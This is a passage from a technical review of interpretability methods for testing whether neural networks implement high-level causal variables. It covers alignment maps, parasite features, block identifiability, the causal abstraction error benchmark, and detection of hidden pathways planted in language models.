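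A swap combines a serial number from one run with serial numbers from another. No ordinary run produces this combination, so whoever builds the map can choose where to send it. They work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, then map the combination to an unused activation that makes the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are always enough unused ones to keep the map invertible. The network passes every test because the map was built using the algorithm's answers.

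With an unrestricted map, a learner that predicts the pressure in the box of particles would fit two models equally well. One computes T and V, and the other computes the scrambled pair T* = 2T + V and V* = T + V and works out the pressure from those. The experimenter could not tell from perfect accuracy which pair the learner had recovered.

Requiring swapped states to look natural might not block the construction. If some real input produces the desired answer, activations extremely close to that input's usually produce it too, so the map can use those.

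### Maps that learn the task themselves

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained increasingly powerful alignment maps, from single neurons to rotations to reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

They began with the equality task and a three-layer network. With linear maps, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which could suggest that the network no longer kept the two equalities there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. It still exceeded 80% when the most powerful map was used on a network with random weights, which could not do the task. Alignment did fail for one algorithm, which copies the first input and computes the answer from it later. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the input was present in the activations but the maps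 were too weak to use it.

The second task, which Makelov and colleagues had used with GPT-2 Small, was to name the person who receives something. The high-level variable was whether the repeated name had come first or second. The models came from Pythia, a family with public checkpoints from throughout training. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem doesn't apply. A random network has learned nothing about the task, so that knowledge must have come from training the map.

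In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training and even before the first step, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Simpler nonlinear maps became perfect later in training, and linear maps came close only once training had finished.

This leaves what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. An experimenter who allows only linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores in another form, but one who allows any map will find the variable whether or not it is there. Researchers had hoped that interventions would settle this same argument about how powerful a probe should be. Méloux and colleagues note that a complicated enough map can also pass a test based on the causal abstraction error, a different score for the same consistency rule.

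### Ways to limit the map

Allowing only linear maps stops the proof from working. A rotation of 16 units has 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to store a separate answer for every pair of inputs. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes whether the left pair matches and what the final answer is, but never whether the right pair matches. An unrestricted map can still align this circuit with the model that computes both equalities, because the right equality can be worked out from the other two values. A linear map cannot, because changing the left equality as the model requires must also change the stored answer from "no" to "yes" for some inputs and from "yes" to "no" for others, and no linear map can do both with the same change in the left equality.

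The limit to linear maps is only as good as the assumption that networks store variables linearly. On Pythia, linear maps became more accurate as the model's own performance improved, which suggests the assumption is reasonable there. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself did on the task. There are also known exceptions, such as the small recurrent networks cited by Geiger, Harding and Icard. These networks were trained to repeat sequences, and they stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's magnitude.

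Another option is to require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to train it. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for all inputs at once, but not that anyone could learn it from a sample. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was low. Their successful alignments with random networks had also passed a held-out test, but that test used names from the training data. The test therefore needs new kinds of input, not just new examples. For the box, the experimenter could train the map on some combinations of temperature and volume and test it on the rest. A serial-number map would not be expected to succeed there. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the variable might be present even if the map had learned too little about it.

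A random baseline would have revealed the problem with the Pythia result immediately, because an eight-layer map scores almost as well on the untrained network as on the trained one. Linear maps score much higher on the trained network, which is evidence that training mattered. But a high baseline score shows only that the map is too powerful, not that the trained network lacks the variable. A baseline also can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network better than the random one.

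Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier version of this problem when they argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. One response is to count only maps that pick out real representations, according to some independent account of what a representation is. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss this option but do not adopt it as a condition for carrying out a computation. They accept the theorem's conclusion that if a map gives complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms, then the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that every such implementation explains anything.

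Geiger, Harding and Icard judge an explanation by whether it predicts behavior that nobody has observed yet. Suppose a child passes the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child compares each pair and then compares the results. We would then expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too. Such an explanation works only if new inputs reach the same internal variable by themselves, which is unlikely if the variable exists only through a map unrelated to how the system works. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that linear alignments can help predict how language models handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

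I think this is the most useful of the four responses for someone testing a designed variable, but it does not refute the theorem. It changes the question from whether an alignment exists to whether the alignment is useful, and it gives no rule for how far a prediction must extend. One argument for it is also weaker than it looks. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps, but that was true only of the algorithm that copies the first input.

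### Parasite features

Linear maps can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". A neuron is added that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but the rest of the model doesn't use it, so the model's behavior stays the same. The experiment then uses a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Copying the internal state's component along that halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can turn "is" into "are". This makes the model appear to choose a singular or plural verb based on the subject's gender, which it never does.

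They call an alignment a *parasite feature* when it links a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can make this link whenever both directions exist and the two groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

UNREAD could pass a swap test even though no later layer reads its temperature coordinate. Suppose another coordinate holds its finished answer to some question, say the value of T + V, and later layers read only that coordinate. For a box with T = 2 and V = 5, UNREAD holds a temperature of 2 and an answer of 7. Copying a temperature of 8 into the first coordinate leaves the answer at 7. But an invertible linear map can use T and "answer minus T" as its coordinates. Copying in T = 8 while holding the difference at 5 changes the answer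 to 13, as a model that adds T and V predicts. Every swap made this way gives the predicted answer, so accuracy is 100%.

*Parasite Features* reports a real case with the same structure. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and researchers had suggested that language models might have an internal variable for this. If so, copying its "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should make the model answer 81 instead of 91. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but earlier work had failed to align its internal states with a carry variable by rotating them. Adding a small linear step on only two coordinates after the rotation made the swaps work on held-out sums.

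Deleting those two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this result is not conclusive. But the researchers could also use the carry signal to add or subtract amounts other than ten, which would make no sense if the signal were the model's own mechanism for carrying.

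Plotting the two coordinates helped tell the cases apart. The researchers moved the model's state to points across the plane and recorded how the output changed. For the carry variable, sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. For a real feature, subject-verb agreement in number, each input already lay in the region that produced its own output.

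These alignments show that some of the earlier limits give little protection. The maps were linear and worked on held-out inputs. A random baseline might not help either, because an untrained model probably has no direction that controls the number of a verb, so the trained model would look better for the wrong reason. It is safer to combine swaps with deletion and to try the same method on a high-level model known to be false. A designer can easily write one, for example by giving the effect of temperature on the answer the wrong sign.

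Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion, in which the steering direction is normally inactive. Here the direction may always be active, so the swapped state can be one that the network also reaches naturally from other inputs. Checking whether states look natural may therefore miss a parasite.

### Which changes of coordinates keep an intervention's meaning

An alignment that is correct for one network may not hold for another, because the other network may store the same variables in different coordinates. Identifiability theory often guarantees recovery only of whole *blocks*, groups of coordinates whose internal arrangement remains unknown. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether setting a block to a value still means the same thing after a change of coordinates.

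Their theorem assumes that each high-level variable depends on one block and that the experimenter tracks where the blocks go. Under these assumptions, applying any invertible map within each block and then reordering the coordinates preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks. Any other invertible change breaks at least one of them.

CUBE and MIX fall on opposite sides of this boundary when T and V are separate blocks. Setting the temperature to 8 means setting CUBE's first coordinate to 512, whatever the volume. In MIX it means setting the coordinates to 8 + V and 8 − V, so the values to set depend on the volume, and neither coordinate determines T by itself. The theorem therefore supports the standard that allows a separate invertible function of each variable over the one that allows affine maps. DAS can still handle MIX, but only because it first searches for axes that undo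 the mixing.

A change outside the boundary may preserve a particular abstraction. In an example from Zaghw and colleagues, the high-level variable is 1 if the bits x₁ and x₂ differ. Flipping both bits whenever a third bit from another block is 1 mixes the blocks, but it never changes whether x₁ and x₂ differ.

The experimenters also tried moving interventions between networks. They generated data from two groups of two variables and trained eleven autoencoders with one two-dimensional block for each group. One served as the reference, and only four of the other ten reconstructed the data well enough to keep. They used labelled examples to find the main variable of each group in the reference network, changed it there, and transferred the edited block to the four retained networks with a fitted affine map. The outputs differed from the correct ones by at most 1.2% of the variance, compared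 with about 0.8% for ordinary reconstruction. This was close to a best case because the networks' structure matched the way the data were generated.

When the two halves of a gas share both temperature and volume, the natural latent is the combination (T, V), which forms a single block. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers carrying over an intervention that sets both variables at once, but not one that changes the temperature and leaves the volume alone.

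## Over thirty metrics compared on simulated systems

Each test so far has come with its own examples, so it is hard to tell how the tests would rank on the same problems. Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems whose high-level behaviour is well understood. The metrics included probes, representational similarity analysis, information-bottleneck scores and interchange interventions.

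### Ten systems and their broken versions

Each system has a microscopic simulation, a high-level account (a few macrovariables and the rules connecting them) and a hand-made map from the microstate to the macrovariables. Méloux and colleagues then deliberately broke each pairing of simulation and account, usually in several ways.

| System | Microscopic simulation | High-level account | One of the broken versions |
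|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 particles that attract and repel each other | The gas laws | Wrong power of temperature |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two population sizes | Animals that also age |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 randomly moving particles | Heat equation | No diffusion |
| Heat in two dimensions | A lattice of vibrating atoms | Heat equation | Diffusion ten times too fast |
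| Ising model | Tiny magnets on atoms that can move | Tiny magnets on a rigid grid | Magnets coupled twice as strongly |
| Compiled transformer | The network's numerical inputs and outputs | A program that ranks numbers by size | Ranks reversed |
| Gene network | Six cells of a fly embryo | One gene switches on another in neighbouring cells | Map points to the wrong cells |
| Logic circuit | Single wires | Addition of two-bit numbers | OR in place of XOR |
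| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates | OR in place of XOR |
| 6502 processor | Transistors | Gates or instructions | One bit stuck at 0 |

Some of the breaks change the simulation and leave the account unchanged. For example, the ideal gas law fails when particles crowd together, so a good metric should show an error when the same law is applied to a dense gas.

### The causal abstraction error

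Méloux and colleagues also propose a metric of their own, the *causal abstraction error* (CAE). It checks at random whether intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. One round on the gas goes like this:

1. Draw an intervention on the macrovariables, such as setting the temperature to 3. Which variables to set, and to what values, is random.
2. Pick a random microstate that the map assigns those values.
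3. In some rounds, also overwrite every microscopic variable that the map leaves out with noise. The account has no place for these variables, so its prediction stays the same.
4. Run the microscopic simulation and the high-level account.
5. Translate the simulation's result into macrovariables and measure how far it is from the account's.

The error is the average over many rounds:

CAE = average of D(account's result, τ(simulation's result)),

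where τ is the map and D is a measure of distance. There is also a version that starts with a microscopic intervention and translates it upwards.

On the gas, the CAE gave graded scores. At low particle density, the ideal gas law predicted pressure with an error of about 0.02. At more than nine times that density, the error was close to 1. When Méloux and colleagues replaced T in the law with T^α, the error was near 0 at α = 1, about 0.7 at α = 0.5 and about 0.42 at α = 1.5.

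They also proved that the total error along a chain of accounts is at most the sum of the errors at each step, provided that the sampling matches at each level and D is the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event). If gates describe the processor's transistors with an error of 0.02, and instructions describe the gates with an error of 0.03, then instructions describe the transistors with an error of at most 0.05.

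To score the four learners, an experimenter can treat their activations as the microstate. Suppose the account is that T and V determine the predicted pressure, and that one round sets T to 8 in a box where it was 2:

| Learner | How to set T to 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | Draw 10,000 new velocities with variance 8 | Passes if later layers compute T |
| CUBE | Store 512 in the first coordinate | Passes if later layers use T³ correctly |
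| MIX | Impossible, since neither coordinate belongs to T alone | Needs a change of axes first |
| UNREAD | Store 8 in the quiet coordinate | Fails, because the output does not change |

The experimenter has to know that CUBE's first coordinate holds T cubed, which a swap doesn't require. If they thought it held T itself, they would store 8, later layers would treat the box as still being at T = 2, and the error would be large.

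### The XOR leak

Step 3 matters most in a small test case that Méloux and colleagues call the XOR backup path. The account is a chain, X → M → Y, in which each bit copies the one before. The simulation contains two more bits, a and b, which the account treats as irrelevant. In the valid system, y = m. In the broken one,

y = m OR (a XOR b).

Both extra bits are 0 in ordinary runs, so the two systems behave identically until somebody disturbs them:

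| m | a | b | y in the valid system | y in the leaky system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Setting M to every possible value while a and b stay at 0 does not expose the leak, nor does flipping both bits together. If the noise sets each bit by a coin toss, a and b differ half the time. When they differ, the leak shows only if m = 0, so if m is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the leak appears in a quarter of the disturbed rounds.

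### What the other metrics missed

Only the causal family of metrics consistently separated valid accounts from broken ones. Observational metrics compare outputs in ordinary runs, and functional metrics compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs. Several functional metrics and the information-bottleneck scores gave high errors even to valid accounts, because they are sensitive to non-causal details of the distributions. Some metrics were usually right when they flagged an account as broken, but they missed many broken accounts.

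The XOR leak is one of six small cases built to fool metrics that rely on ordinary runs. Interchange intervention accuracy caught two of them:

| What is wrong | Interchange interventions | CAE without noise | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden resource affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| XOR leak | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| An intermediate value is 1.5 times too large, and a later rule compensates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
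| The account has m affecting y, but it does not | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A rule is wrong for a state that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The account leaves out m's effect on y | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The third case is debatable. The simulation computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the broken account has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Setting m to 6 gives z = 9 in the simulation and 7 in the account. Swapping in m from a run with x = 4 gives 11 in both, because each copies its own value of m. The account's m is always 1.5 times the simulation's, so it is the same variable in different units, and the learner has recovered it by every standard on the ladder except strict equality. An experimenter who fitted the unit conversion before setting m would find no difference in z.

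Working through the published equations by hand also gives a different pair of successes for interchange interventions than the published results do. In the last case, swapping m changes the simulation's y but not the account's, which should expose the mistake. In the fifth, swaps copy only values that arise in ordinary runs, and the account is right about all of those, so swaps should not expose its mistake. The total is two out of six either way. The discrepancy may come from how the implementation chooses source runs and variables to swap.

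The other families did poorly partly because no score can separate two systems that give it identical data. The comparison was also a poor test of some metrics. Méloux and colleagues warn that they computed the Sobol indices, which divide an output's variance among its inputs, from too few samples for the results to count as evidence against them. Probes score perfectly on systems like the gas, where the simulator reports the macrovariables directly, but those scores are little evidence of how well probes work on the hidden layers of a trained network.

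### How many interventions it takes

Suppose a mistake shows up in a fraction p of tests. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so catching it with 95% probability takes

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

tests. If half of all rounds include the noise step, the XOR leak shows up in one round in eight, which means 23 rounds. In the other direction, 30 rounds without a single disagreement rule out only mistakes that affect more than about 10% of cases.

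Méloux and colleagues checked this on transformers compiled to rank the numbers in a list. Their broken account failed only when the first number was the smallest, which has probability 1/ℓ in a random list of length ℓ. The formula gives 8 tests for lists of three and 44 for lists of fifteen. The measured number of tests grew in proportion to list length, and the larger size of the transformers did not increase it further.

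The formula assumes that one disagreement is enough to show that an account is wrong. If even a valid account has a small random error in each test, with standard deviation σ, a mistake of size d raises the average error by only pd. This increase is detectable only if it is large enough compared with the random error in the average, which is about σ/√n after n tests. The number of tests needed therefore grows in proportion to (σ/pd)², so a mistake half as common takes four times as many tests to detect. The gas, whose measurements are noisy, did need more interventions than the 30 or so that were enough for most systems.

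With those 30 interventions, Méloux and colleagues also had a valid account to compare with the broken one. They computed each score 100 times for each account, then compared the two sets. Someone studying a trained network usually has a single account and no valid version to compare it with.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a lower bound on an account's *fidelity* (one minus its average disagreement with the network it describes) that remains valid even if the experimenter watches the results come in and stops when satisfied. Asiaee tested the method on simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits. For one with an estimated fidelity of 0.99, it took 64 interventions to certify at least 0.90 and 252 to certify at least 0.95. A simpler bound that ignores how much the results vary needed 1,141 and 6,888.

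The choice of interventions mattered more than their number. Another simplified network's fidelity fell from 0.98 to 0.56 when the chance of swapping each hidden unit rose from 10% to 50%. At 50%, none of the simplified networks could be certified at 0.90. A fidelity score or a CAE is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter reports how they drew the interventions.

### Leaks that no input opens

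Earlier work had also tested supposedly irrelevant parts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* replaces activations that should not matter with activations from other inputs and checks that behaviour stays the same. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used a similar step to train transformers that contain a known circuit. Without this step, training could produce networks in which the parts assigned to the circuit passed every swap test while other parts still influenced the output.

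But neither method would catch the XOR leak, which only noise opens. Because a and b are 0 for every input, copying their values from another input changes nothing. Whether the leak makes the account wrong depends on what the account is for, much as Grant and colleagues argue that the harm of an unnatural internal state depends on the claim being tested. An account of what the network does on its normal inputs can be correct despite the leak, since none of those inputs opens it. Anyone who plans to edit the network or use it on unfamiliar inputs has reason to care about the leak.

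In the fifth small case, noise sometimes pushed the valid system into states it would never normally reach, which raised the valid account's error and made it harder to distinguish from the broken one.

Liu and Chen (2026) studied the same problem in real language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added hidden pathways to four models and set the thresholds so that none of the test prompts activated them. The models' answers to those prompts stayed the same, but interventions could activate the pathways. One task was to continue phrases like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When they trained distributed alignment search on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, those pathways accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of its successes.

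Measuring how far an edited state lay from natural ones did not identify these cases. Holding later neurons within their normal ranges and measuring how much of the decision disappeared worked better. When single neurons left their normal range, this method ranked a success that depended on a planted pathway above a genuine one at least 82% of the time. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, it did so between 39% and 70% of the time on the three larger models, where guessing would give 50%. An experimenter could add the same check to the CAE. If noise in the left-out variables changes the output, but holding later neurons to their normal ranges removes the change, the leak probably plays no part in ordinary runs.

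It is unclear how often such pathways occur naturally. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for subject–verb agreement in one setting, where the search could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

### From a given account to a trained learner

The benchmark tests whether a metric can judge an account that somebody has already written. It doesn't involve training a learner to find the macrovariables. In the gas, the simulator outputs pressure, volume and temperature directly, so a low CAE supports the gas law but doesn't show whether a network has found temperature. The only neural network among the ten systems is the compiled transformer, and its map covers only inputs and outputs, so the benchmark doesn't test any hidden layer. Gupta and colleagues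 also point out that compiled transformers, unlike trained ones, have mostly zero weights and activations.

The ten systems provide little evidence for the noise step either, because most of their maps omit no variables. Méloux and colleagues name only the logic circuit and the gene network as exceptions, but their detailed description of the logic circuit lists no omitted variables. Support for the step therefore comes mainly from the hidden resource and the XOR leak.

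All the high-level accounts are deterministic. For a random simulation like the gas, Méloux and colleagues compared distributions of results, which shows whether boxes of hot gas in general behave as the account predicts, but not what a particular box would have done at a higher temperature with the same random kicks.

They also designed the winning metric and the test cases, and they set the thresholds for passing (at most 0.10 for a valid account and at least 0.15 for a broken one) after seeing the scores. They chose the six small cases to represent failures that causal tests are meant to catch, so a causal metric was likely to win. The comparison is still useful because it shows that causal metrics differ from one another and which step causes the difference. They have released the code and invite other researchers to add systems.

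Contrived maps can still pass. The main safeguard that Méloux and colleagues offer is to give each macrovariable its own separate group of microscopic variables. This would rule out the map that let UNREAD pass a swap test, because that map used "answer minus T" as a coordinate and so combined two stored numbers. But it would also rule out MIX, which does hold T and V. Allowing every invertible linear change of axes would let MIX pass, but it would also allow the map used for UNREAD.

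The noise step is also easy to avoid. It disturbs only variables that the map leaves out, and the benchmark lets whoever writes the map exempt variables by labelling them internal. If a map assigns every unit of a network to a macrovariable or labels it internal, the noise step has nothing to disturb, and the full CAE is no stricter than the version without noise. Sutter and colleagues suggest deciding case by case how much complexity to allow in a map in exchange for accuracy, and the CAE also leaves that decision to the experimenter.
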